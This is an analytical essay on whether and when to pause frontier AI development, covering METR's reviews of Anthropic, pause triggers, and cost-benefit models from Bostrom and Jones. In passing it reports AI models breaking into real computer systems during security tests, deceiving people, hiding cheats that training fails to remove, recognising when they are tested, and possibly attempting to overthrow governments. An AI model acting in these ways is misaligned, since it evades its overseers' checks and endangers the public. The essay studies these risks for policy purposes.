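There would be little reason to give safety research more time if it were already well ahead of capabilities. The best evidence on how fast capabilities are advancing comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' claims about risk. METR spent 11 weeks investigating research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found benchmark scores for the company's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself.

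At 1.9 times the old rate, a step in capability that used to take a year takes a little over six months. Safety researchers then have that much less time to study each generation of models, so they get less done on each one unless their own work has sped up too.

They may have, since the same tools are available to them. Anthropic's employees told METR that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and it is hard to reconcile with a twofold gain in progress. Either the employees overestimate how much the model helps, or much of the work they now do faster was not what limited progress.

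Safety research may also get faster if AI systems take over more of it. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher able to advance both deep learning and alignment by March 2028, The Indian Express reports. Such a system would make a pause more useful, because a company could put thousands of these AI researchers to work on safety while its capability research was paused.

But AI systems that do research will probably do best on faults that can be scored, such as how often a model lies on a set of test questions, because they can try one fix after another and see which works. Much of alignment can't be scored this way, and somebody has to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. Automation therefore seems likely to speed up fixing known faults more than finding unknown ones.

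The October review by METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, is mainly about unknown faults. In August, Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed no conclusions.

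According to Mowshowitz, they questioned Anthropic's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. The company's argument depends partly on what its models can't do. Its *Risk Report* (2026) makes it a main claim that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and lists among its limitations that they may be better at it than the company believes.

If AI systems are judged low-risk partly because their capabilities are limited, that judgment weakens as capabilities grow, and at Anthropic they are growing about twice as fast as before. This supports the view that safety work is falling behind. But most of the evidence concerns one company that allows outside scrutiny, and rivals that publish less could be doing better or worse.

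### The case for waiting until models are stronger

Nora Belrose's main argument against the pause proposed in 2023 was that it would make alignment research worse. Engineers rarely get a complex system right on the first attempt, so they build it, see what goes wrong and correct it. A halt at GPT-4's level would have left researchers testing their ideas on models that she thought developers could already align pretty well.

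Belrose pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when people who worried about alignment had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran a few toy experiments. She thought little of this work had proved useful and some had done harm by entrenching false ideas. She also said alignment and capability research are hard to separate, because techniques such as training on human ratings made models both safer and more useful. If so, it may be impossible to stop capability research while alignment research continues.

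The comparison is weaker than it looks because the researchers of 2019 had no capable models, whereas researchers during a pause would have the best ones yet built. How much they could learn depends on how closely those models resemble the dangerous ones, which changes from year to year. Amodei, who agrees with Belrose about 2023, compares alignment research on that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he calls today's models, which can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, an almost endless gold mine of insight.

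Belrose's optimism about alignment itself has held up less well. She argued that a model's secret plan was very unlikely to survive training, because the software that adjusts the model can access every value inside it. But the software adjusts the model according to how its behaviour is graded. If a well-hidden cheat earns the same grade as honest work, the grade doesn't push the model away from cheating, which fits what Christiano describes.

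The usual reply to her objection about learning is to pause later, when models are more informative but not yet dangerous. To see what this depends on, suppose a dangerous system is three years away, and safety researchers learn more each year because the models they study resemble it more closely. A year's work is worth 1 unit with the first year's models, 2 with the second year's and 3 with the third year's. The chance of catastrophe starts at 30% and falls by 2 percentage points for each unit completed before the dangerous system arrives. A twelve-month pause gives researchers a second year with whatever models they have at the time.

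| Hypothetical policy | Units of safety work | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 | 18% |
| Twelve months gained early | 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 7 | 16% |
| Twelve months gained late | 1 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 9 | 12% |

The late pause removes three times as much risk only because the example assumes that researchers learn three times as much from later models. The example also assumes that the late pause happens. If developers might miss the right moment, the expected reduction from the late pause is 6 points multiplied by the chance that it starts in time, compared with a certain 2 points from the early pause. The late pause then removes more risk on average if that chance is above one in three. If researchers learned only 20% more from late models than from early ones, the chance would have to be above 83%.

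Automated researchers make late months more valuable if the rules let companies use them for safety work. If unused chips piled up during an early pause and companies then rushed through the third year's models in six months, researchers would lose 1.5 units and the risk would end up at 19%, higher than with no pause.

The two pauses are about equally good for lawmaking. With either one, the dangerous system arrives in four years instead of three, so legislators have the same amount of time, as long as they don't wait for the pause before they start.

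### Pauses that begin on a trigger

A conditional pause is meant to get the benefits of stopping late without guessing the date in advance. One trigger discussed in the 2023 debate was an AI system's ability to copy itself and keep running without help. Evaluators would split this ability into subtasks, and a developer would have to stop once its model could do, say, 80% of them with 80% reliability. The developer could continue only after producing enough evidence that the model would not cause the harm in question.

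A conditional pause has several attractions besides the better models. It is easier to pass because nobody has to give up anything they are already doing. People who think the danger is remote can sign up, since they expect the trigger never to be met. If it is met, the evidence may persuade governments to pause for longer than they would have accepted beforehand. Supporters also say that setting the trigger well below the dangerous level would address the worry about stopping too late.

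That answer works only if somebody notices when a model passes the trigger, and the record from 2026 is discouraging. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that automates research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the company's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The review came out on November 5, so METR still wasn't certain sixteen weeks later. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, she concluded from METR's research and Anthropic's policy that the company had already passed its line for "dramatic acceleration". Outsiders can't settle the matter themselves, because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what might slow the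 acceleration.

In May, METR (2026) had also concluded that Anthropic's previous report, from February, did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic may well have been right about the risk both times. But a trigger for a pause needs a measurement that both sides will accept at the time, because a months-long dispute uses up the time the pause was supposed to gain.

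Incidents make poor triggers too if developers find them late. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, and found three. In August it found a fourth, dating from January, in a set of transcripts the scan had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed, of roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for a model to review, and the company found nothing else as serious. The search was thorough and its result is somewhat reassuring, but a rule that required a pause after such a break-in would have taken effect seven months late.

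Tests can also fail because a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic concedes in the same risk report that this awareness may be more common than it believes, and that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Sudden changes are a particular problem for a conditional pause, because one training run could take a model from safely below the trigger to well past the point of danger.

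A company also might not obey a requirement to pause. Anthropic used to promise that it would unilaterally slow or stop development if it could not show that its models were safe enough. It dropped that commitment in 2026, and Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the new policy as a plan of action that Anthropic can rewrite at any time. He also cites a critic who argues that if the company doesn't trust itself to measure the capabilities that would trigger a pause, this is a further sign that voluntary self-government isn't working. It is at least a reason to put the trigger in law and have someone other than the developer measure those capabilities, because the developer has the most to gain from a dangerous model just when it should be stopping work on it.

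Putting a trigger for a pause into law, or into an agreement with a rival, takes time, and there may not be enough left once the trigger is met. Christiano therefore thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they and governments have the security, governance and risk management to slow down sharply later. In the hypothetical example, if there is only a 30% chance of stopping in time without preparation, a late pause is worth 1.8 points, slightly less than the early one. If the year-long early pause also raised that chance to 80%, it and the possible later pause would together be worth 6.8 points, but could require up to twenty-four months of pausing.

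Governments could prepare while training continues, which is roughly what the employees' letter of July 2026 asked for. Slowing down first makes sense if the preparations would otherwise take too long. But if an early pause ended without visible results, people might conclude that its supporters had raised a false alarm, and refuse a later pause.

### One or two extra years, or many more

Amodei believes that if developers had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and used it for alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disagrees. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown", and that researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent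 AI. Nate Soares thinks a halt may have to last for decades.

Part of this disagreement comes from different targets. Suppose, purely for illustration, that safety work during a pause halves the risk every h years. After t years the remaining risk is

R(t) = R(0) × 2^(−t/h)

where R(0) is the risk with no pause. If that is 20% and h is one year, two years of work bring the risk down to 5%, which is a great reduction. Getting it to 1% takes a little over four years. So Amodei and Lifland could both be right about the same pause, because a risk can fall a long way and still be far from very small.

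The rest of the disagreement is about h, the time it takes to halve the risk. If alignment is hard enough that h is five years, two years of work leave the risk at about 15%, and reaching 1% takes nearly 22 years. This is why people who think alignment is very hard ask for halts that seem extreme to others. Fear of AI also doesn't by itself make a short pause attractive. Someone who puts the risk at 80% but expects a year's research to change almost nothing has less reason to want a one-year pause than someone who puts it at 10% and expects a year to halve it.

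The evidence from 2026 gives some support to each side. Several failures at AI companies look like things careful people could fix within a year or two. Contractors' chats went unfiltered, and a misconfiguration connected test models to the open internet. If most of the danger comes from errors like these, Amodei's estimate is reasonable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment and is not persuaded by it. If models cheat because of how developers train them, better operations will catch more of the cheating without removing its cause. Amodei also needs more than the case for low risk that Anthropic made in August, because it relies partly on limited capability, which will not protect anyone from a superintelligent system. His claim is easier to believe about the next few generations of models than about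 superintelligence.

A long halt is open to Belrose's objection, however, because researchers who spent twenty years with the models of 2026 would probably learn less and less from them. Developers could instead pause repeatedly, stopping until they can show that a small step forward is safe, then taking it, studying the result and stopping again. This would give researchers both time and stronger models, but the process might still last for decades and would need rules that survive many changes of government.

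The two sides also differ in whose cooperation they need. The United States might be able to delay for a year or two without losing its lead over China, but Lifland thinks a pause of many years would outlast that lead, so his plan depends on an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing the race.

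Lifland wants to stop immediately. If the shorter forecasts of AI progress are right, that would be a late pause, unlike the early one that Belrose opposed in 2023. According to Mowshowitz, a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Christiano thinks that AI systems could attempt to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. Forecasts like these have often been wrong, but some have underestimated the pace of progress. For example, Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected AI to speed up research by only 15 to 30% this year.

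## What delay costs, and the case for going faster

Delaying AI to allow more safety work is worthwhile only if the delay prevents more harm than it causes. During a delay, people keep dying of diseases that AI-aided medicine might have cured, incomes rise more slowly than they could have, and humanity stays exposed to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, that advanced AI might help control. But these are losses only if AI would have turned out well, because a system that caused a catastrophe would not have delivered those benefits.

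### A break-even sum

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who was among the first to warn about superintelligence, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that going without it isn't safe either. He cites the roughly 170,000 people who die every day, which is about 62 million a year out of a population of 8.2 billion.

Suppose that a safe superintelligence would prevent every one of those deaths from the day it arrived. A year's delay then costs 62 million lives, and saves lives only by making extinction less likely. The two sides balance when

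Δp × N = f × D

where Δp is the reduction in the chance of extinction, N is the number of people alive, D is the number of deaths in a year, and f is the share of those deaths that AI would have prevented. With f = 1, Δp is 62 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.76 percentage points.

How demanding that is depends on the initial risk. For someone who puts the risk at 20%, the year has to remove less than a twenty-fifth of it, but for someone who puts it at 1%, the year has to remove three-quarters. A ten-year pause has to remove about 7.6 percentage points, so someone who puts the whole risk at 5% can't justify that pause by counting only the lives of people alive today, even if the research eliminated the risk entirely.

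The answer also moves with what AI would achieve and what we count.

| Assumption | Points of extinction risk a year's delay must remove |
|---|---|
| AI would prevent every death | 0.76 |
| AI would prevent half of deaths | 0.38 |
| AI would prevent one death in ten | 0.08 |
| Every death, but with a 20% chance that AI goes catastrophically wrong anyway | 0.60 |
| Every death, counted in life-years, with no effect on ageing | 0.19 |
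| Every death, counting 100 billion future people as well | 0.06 |

The life-years row uses Bostrom's estimate that the average person has about 40 years left, so an extinction would take away 328 billion years of life. Most people who die in a given year are old, and the row assumes that a cure would give each of them ten more years, so the delay would take away 620 million. If AI also stopped ageing, an 80-year-old would lose as long a future as a 20-year-old, and the result would go back to 0.76.

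Under most actual proposals, f is well below 1 because existing models and specialised medical systems stay in use. The sum should include only the deaths that the forbidden models would have prevented.

If a pause makes the whole rollout of cures happen a year later, the same number of people miss out, only at a later date, however long cures take to reach patients. But the cost shrinks if discoveries would have spent that year waiting for approval anyway. Amodei writes that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process, and expects AI to jam that process unless regulators reform it. With the queue that long, a year without stronger models might delay cures by much less than a year.

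Counting future generations changes the comparison most, because extinction would prevent all their lives while a short delay would prevent hardly any. In the forum debate, Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) cited Bostrom's early argument that a delay of over ten million years could be worthwhile if it reduced existential risk by one percentage point. Barnett disputes the argument's premises, including that people alive today are replaceable and that a civilisation delayed by a million years would turn out just as good.

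Even someone who accepts those premises has to consider dangers other than AI. If those dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and superintelligence would remove them, each year of delay adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, no matter how many future people we count. Scott Alexander puts the odds of collapse within a century without AI at better than even, which works out to about 0.7% a year. That is almost the same threshold as counting deaths gives, although his figure includes collapses that humanity would survive. A person who cares mainly about the far future should therefore worry less about the cures a pause would delay than about whether AI would make pandemics and wars less likely.

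### How much risk faster growth is worth

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for much faster growth. In the simpler of the two models that Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, sets out, society chooses how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year raises consumption per person by g, say 10%, and carries a chance δ of ending the world. The best choice is to keep going until

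v(c) = g / δ

where c is consumption per person and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American policymakers' valuations imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000. Consumption is around $40,000 a person, so v is now about 6.

Another year of AI brings a gain of g, the growth rate, and an expected loss of δ × v, where δ is the yearly risk of catastrophe and v is the value people place on survival relative to extra income. If growth is 10%, the yearly risk is 1% and v is 6, the gain of 10 exceeds the expected loss of 6, so society should carry on. As people get richer, v rises because they have more to lose and need extra money less. Society should stop when v reaches 10, where the expected loss equals the gain. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should never start, because the expected loss is already 12.

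How long it takes to get from 6 to 10 depends on γ, a measure of how fast the value of extra money falls as people get richer. When γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, and society runs the AI for 40 years. This makes people 55 times richer but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, no amount of wealth can raise wellbeing above a certain ceiling. Society then stops after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have taken a 4% chance of extinction. Jones says that the risk figures are made up, and the exercise is useful mainly for showing how much the result depends on γ, which is unrelated to AI.

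His second model turns the choice into a single gamble. Everybody dies at once with some probability, and otherwise AI brings fast growth and perhaps longer lives. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| If the gamble succeeds | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption immediately | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
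| Growth of 10% a year, and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2 or 3, which Jones considers more realistic than 1, even infinite wealth justifies little risk. Longer lives justify a great deal of risk, because they offset the risk of death directly and extra years don't lose value the way extra money does. The economic case for hurrying therefore depends mostly on medical advances that lengthen lives.

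If AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, giving more weight to future generations cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% for γ = 2. If AI also halves the death rate, giving them more weight raises the acceptable risk to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. But that result assumes that people who refuse the gamble today never get another chance at longer lives. Supporters of a pause want to take the gamble later at better odds, and Jones acknowledges that delaying until the risk is lower may be the best choice. Tom Houlden's extension of the model, *The AI Dilemma*, allows a pause. Houlden corrected an error in the code in August 2025 and found that some pause was optimal under certain settings.

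We can also use Jones's numbers to estimate the harm from a year's lost growth. Suppose AI would raise growth from 2% to 10% a year, and a pause delays this by one year. Everyone would be permanently about 8% poorer than without the pause. With Jones's baseline discounting, and assuming AI doesn't affect death rates, that loss is as bad as an increase in extinction risk of about 0.7 percentage points if γ is 1, or about 0.2 if γ is 2. So lost growth probably matters less than lost cures, provided that AI would deliver the cures.

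In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of his scenarios, even without counting future generations. On the usual American valuation of about $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head. In a draft of the same work, Jones notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. This supports spending a lot on safety, but not necessarily delaying AI. If researchers are short of money and chips more than time, governments could fund them without stopping AI development.

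### When to launch superintelligence

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. His simplest sum compares launching it immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it, and about 1,400 with it, because everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

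(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%. The 97% figure therefore rests almost entirely on the assumption that superintelligence ends ageing, and on the absence of any option to wait.

His next model adds that option. The chance of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls at a rate r as safety work proceeds. The yearly chance of death is m₀ before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ after it (1/1,400, or about 0.07%). The best waiting time is

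t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

and if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. The idea is to wait for as long as another year of safety work reduces the danger of the launch by more than it adds to people's chance of dying first. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these results:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
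|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The wait is short when safety work is very fast, because the work is soon done, and usually also when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. It is longest at speeds in between. If the risk starts at 20% and takes five years to halve, the formula gives a wait of just over two years, followed by a launch with about a 15% chance of killing everyone. Few supporters of a long halt would accept that, mostly because they also count the people who would never be born if humanity died out.

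The formula uses an annual death rate of 2.5%, which would mean about 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number. That rate is an average over the rest of people's lives, including their old age, so it exaggerates how many would die during a short wait. With today's rate of 0.76%, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year goes from eight months to about eleven years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because people alive now would grow older while they waited and die at a higher rate. But the correction is so large that nobody should quote the short waits as a finding about the real world.

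In the same case, changing other assumptions can lengthen or shorten the best wait by years. Discounting the future by 3% a year lengthens it to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the best choice is to launch immediately. Adding a moderate dislike of risk raises the best wait to 1.1 years.

Bostrom then lets the speed of safety work vary. He assumes that progress is moderate until a system capable of superintelligence exists, very fast for about four months after that, fairly fast for another year, and slower from then on. In one of his scenarios, if the risk starts at 20% and the system is five years away, the best plan would be to build it immediately, if that were possible, and then hold it back for about sixteen months. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." This plan is an extreme version of the late pause, with acceleration beforehand.

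The burst of fast safety work is an assumption, but a plausible one, because researchers would have the real system to study. A more serious problem is the model's assumption that all the danger comes at launch, so a finished system does no harm while its developer studies it. The attack on Hugging Face is a reason to doubt that. If a system can do serious damage before release, hurrying to build it is much less attractive.

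Bostrom also finds that a rule that responds to safety test results does better than a fixed date. In one scenario, tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years, and in another they shorten it from 6.3 to 4.2 years. This favours pauses that end with a test, as long as the people in charge act on the result.

Waiting would hurt some people more than others. Old and sick people have the most reason to want superintelligence soon, because they may not live to see a later launch. Jones similarly expects poor people to accept more risk than rich people, since extra income is worth more to the poor. Many old people would still want to wait for the sake of their grandchildren, just as many young people would want to hurry to help their grandparents.

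On LessWrong, one critic of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* predicted that people would cite its calculations as a vague case for acceleration. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse focusing only on existing people, all things considered, and had studied that focus as one part of a more complicated ethical view. His paper doesn't recommend any particular policy, but it shows that people who care only about those now alive can still favour a pause, and that the length they should favour depends heavily on how fast safety work proceeds.

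### Pauses that never end

All these calculations assume that a pause ends when it should. Barnett thinks it might not. In 2023 he estimated a 10–50% chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years through legal restrictions with no fixed expiry date.

He sorts past moratoriums into those that ended quickly and those that became lasting bans. The first group includes the 1974 halt to recombinant DNA research and the 2014 halt to experiments that make viruses more dangerous. In the second, a 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests turned into the 1963 treaty, and many countries still forbid human cloning and heritable changes to human genes.

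Barnett sees three ways AI could join the second group. Governments might ban it openly. They might extend a temporary pause, as Germany did after the 2011 Fukushima accident, when a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy became part of a plan to close every plant. Or they might regulate so strictly that nobody can build anything. He thinks this is roughly what happened to American nuclear power, whose capacity has barely grown since 1990.

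He expects an AI pause to be extended by default, because nobody knows how to prove that a system is safe when the main fear is that it will hide its intentions. The compute overhang from a long pause would also make restarting look more dangerous. People who want to protect their jobs could keep a pause going after its original supporters were satisfied.

Bostrom adds that officials could keep postponing a launch even if they aren't hostile to AI, particularly if they are healthy enough to expect to live for decades. He compares them to someone who has resolved to swim but stands at the edge of cold water and keeps deciding to get in a little later. He thinks competition would normally prevent this, so the danger is greatest when one international body controls the timing.

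Even a small chance that a short pause becomes a long one greatly increases the expected harm from delay. Suppose that a one-year pause has a 10% chance of lasting twenty years instead. Its expected length is then 2.9 years. If AI would have prevented every death, the pause has to reduce extinction risk by about 2.2 percentage points to break even, compared with 0.76 if it were certain to last one year. The extra years would also do some good for safety, which makes this reduction easier to achieve. Barnett's 10–50% covers every route to a long ban, including those that don't start with a short pause, so it isn't an estimate of the chance that a short pause becomes a long one.

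Most replies to Barnett concern whether a long pause could last. He argues that any country could get rich by breaking the agreement and that training would keep getting cheaper, so maintaining a pause for more than a few decades would probably take a global police state. One commenter answered that governments would almost certainly prefer to drop the pause. If so, the need for a police state is a reason to expect that a pause won't last forever. Barnett's two worries are in tension, because the more AI is worth, the worse a permanent ban would be, but the harder it would be to keep. Katja Grace similarly says that people won't forget about such a valuable technology. The bans on cloning lasted partly because few people stood to gain much from breaking them.

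Another commenter wanted strong restrictions on dangerous systems to last indefinitely, with each kind of system permitted once experts considered it safe. Barnett said he could accept permanent rules against dangerous AI if people knew how to write them, but objected to halting the technology itself. The two positions are closer than their authors made them sound, though they would still differ over who has to prove what. A regulator that never found the proof sufficient would in effect impose a ban.

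PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* accepts that AI could become taboo, and proposes to prevent this by stating in advance when development should resume and by restricting only the largest general models. Stated conditions help only if somebody can meet them. PauseAI would let development resume once it is possible to build provably safe AI, but Barnett doubts that anyone could meet such a standard within decades, or perhaps centuries. A group that expects catastrophe by default may find so long a delay acceptable, but the condition doesn't remove the risk of a permanent pause.

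The risk that a pause becomes permanent depends on its design. When a leading company pauses alone, the pause ends as competitors catch up. A law with an expiry date ends unless legislators vote to renew it. A treaty that lasts until experts agree could easily remain in force after everyone who signed it has died. An expiry date prevents a pause from becoming permanent by default but may end it before the danger has passed. Drafters might therefore combine an expiry date with a safety test that could end the pause early, and require a new vote to extend the pause beyond that date. Germany's experience suggests that the vote would not always go as the drafters intended.

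Barnett also observed in 2023 that opinion was moving towards an indefinite pause, and later calls to prohibit superintelligence fit that observation. But three years on, the White House opposes even state laws that would not limit the speed of training. In the United States, at least, a pause that was meant to be temporary but can't be ended still looks much less likely than no pause.

### What acceleration would speed up

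Accelerationists make the medical argument most bluntly. In his Techno-Optimist Manifesto of October 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are a form of murder. The same reasoning could apply to deaths caused by an AI system released too soon, so the argument works only if going faster saves lives on balance.

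The label "accelerationist" is also as loose as "for pausing." In early 2026, the mathematician Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead* described papers by Bostrom and Amodei as arguments for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Yet Bostrom's plan includes a pause at the most dangerous stage, and Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown that September. It is more useful to ask what a particular measure speeds up, for whom, and what happens to safety work in the meantime.

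Faster permits for data centres add computing capacity, which companies can use to train new models or run existing ones. Bostrom notes that taxes on data centres would slow AI at the margin, and faster permits would presumably speed it up. During a pause on training, new data centres would mainly let more people use existing models, but companies would also have more chips ready when the pause ended. A person could reasonably support faster permits on the condition that large training runs need separate permission.

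The effect of overriding state AI laws depends on what Congress puts in their place. Doug Fiefia's bill in Utah would not have slowed training, so blocking bills like it saves developers little time and leaves the public with less information. Amodei's company, Anthropic, supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois while also asking for a federal standard. Amodei now wants Congress to require independent tests of the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. The government could then block the release of a model that failed. Such a law could override every state's rules and still leave the country with stricter regulation than before.

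Public funding for the largest training runs would bring stronger models sooner, while funding for evaluation, secure data centres or alignment research might make a pause shorter or unnecessary. Some funding would do both, because better methods for controlling a model also make it more useful to customers.

Chip exports divide accelerationists. Selling advanced chips to more countries speeds up AI worldwide and increases chipmakers' revenue, but it may also help rivals catch up. An American whose priority is staying ahead of China therefore has reason to favour export controls, which Bostrom lists among the measures that slow AI. Amodei also supports them, although he wants a slowdown, unlike most people who talk of winning the race.

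Faster approval of medicines is the easiest of these measures to combine with a pause, because it doesn't require a stronger general model. Amodei worries more that regulation will hold back AI's uses in medicine than that it will miss important risks there, and the reverse for frontier models. He suggests that regulators decide now what evidence they would need before letting AI predictions replace some animal tests, or letting researchers build a trial's comparison group from existing data instead of recruiting more patients.

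If such reforms cut the approval time from seven and a half years to five, a drug discovered a year late because of a pause would still reach patients a year and a half earlier than it would today. With the reforms and no pause, patients would get it a year sooner still. Better medicine would also make waiting less deadly. Bostrom gives the example of a breakthrough that slows age-related decline by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. A fifty-year wait would then carry a smaller risk of death than a ten-year wait does now. People who want a very long halt therefore have an especially strong reason to want faster medical research.

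This combination has limits. Approving drugs based on AI predictions will harm patients if the predictions are wrong, and a specialised system that designs medicines might also help design a weapon. PauseAI would exempt small, narrow systems, such as those for medical diagnosis, but concedes that a powerful enough narrow model could develop dangerous general abilities.

### Speeding up defences first

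Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a more selective kind of acceleration in his November 2023 essay "My Techno-Optimism". He wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, such as cleaner indoor air against pandemics and more secure software against hackers. He also wants to avoid giving one company or government control over everyone else. In a January 2025 follow-up, he considered what to do if liability rules proved too weak. He suggested building the capacity to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment, which would be a more drastic stop than many campaigners ask for.

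The same tool can often be used for both attack and defense. A model that finds weaknesses in software helps whoever uses it first, so a defensive policy has to control the order in which people get it. Anthropic did this by staggering the release of its Mythos-class models, which delayed wider access and sped up defensive work. Cleaner air is a simpler case because it protects people against a new virus whether or not anybody pauses AI.

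In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan gave another reason to strengthen defences. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* sorts views of AI by how seriously they take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a new capability and its effects. The researchers place many AI chief executives among those who think that AI is transformative and that the bottlenecks will give way, as in predictions that a century of progress will fit into a few years. They themselves think that AI is transformative but that people and organisations will change slowly, and that the pace will depend more on this than on the models. They want reformed institutions and a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one. They think the most neglected defence is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

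*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, predicted that AI's large economic and social effects would take decades. It warned that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. For example, a pause that concentrated AI in a few licensed companies might leave everyone else less able to adapt to it.

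If they are right about bottlenecks, the benefits of hurrying and the losses from a short pause are both smaller than Bostrom's calculations suggest, because hospitals, regulators and employers would take years to absorb what existing models can already do. But the bottlenecks may not slow the dangers equally. A new medicine has to pass through trials and reach clinics, while an AI company can use a new model in its own research the day training finishes. METR's finding that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress suggests that this part of the economy adapts fast. Kapoor and colleagues think recursive self-improvement needs more evidence, and say their new research organisation will study it. If it does arrive while hospitals are still working through earlier discoveries, a year's delay in frontier training would do patients relatively little harm and give safety researchers time when they most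 needed it.

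## What rivals do when one side slows down

Calculations of what a year's delay gains or loses usually assume that the delay is worldwide. If the leading developer stops but its closest rival continues on schedule, the lead shrinks, and the first dangerous system may come from a developer that takes fewer precautions. This is the competition argument against a pause, and its strength depends mostly on who stops.

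### One company, one country or everyone

A company that stops alone can delay dangerous AI by no more than its lead over the next company. If it is three months ahead and halts for a year, a competitor builds the dangerous system three months later than the leader would have, and the other nine months add no delay. According to Fudan University, Anthropic proposed that leading laboratories slow or pause training together, and said that one laboratory stopping alone would accomplish much less.

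A government can pause AI development at all its companies at once, so the delay lasts until foreign developers catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, but thinks China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from copying American work.

If all the main competitors stop, the delay lasts as long as they keep their word. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, describes a delay that could last decades. No competitor overtakes another unless somebody cheats, so the competition argument depends on whether rivals would sign and comply.

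### When stopping is the best choice

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two countries that each choose whether to race or pause. Each country's payoff includes 1 for surviving and another 4 for full control over powerful AI. They share control equally if both race or both pause. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both race.

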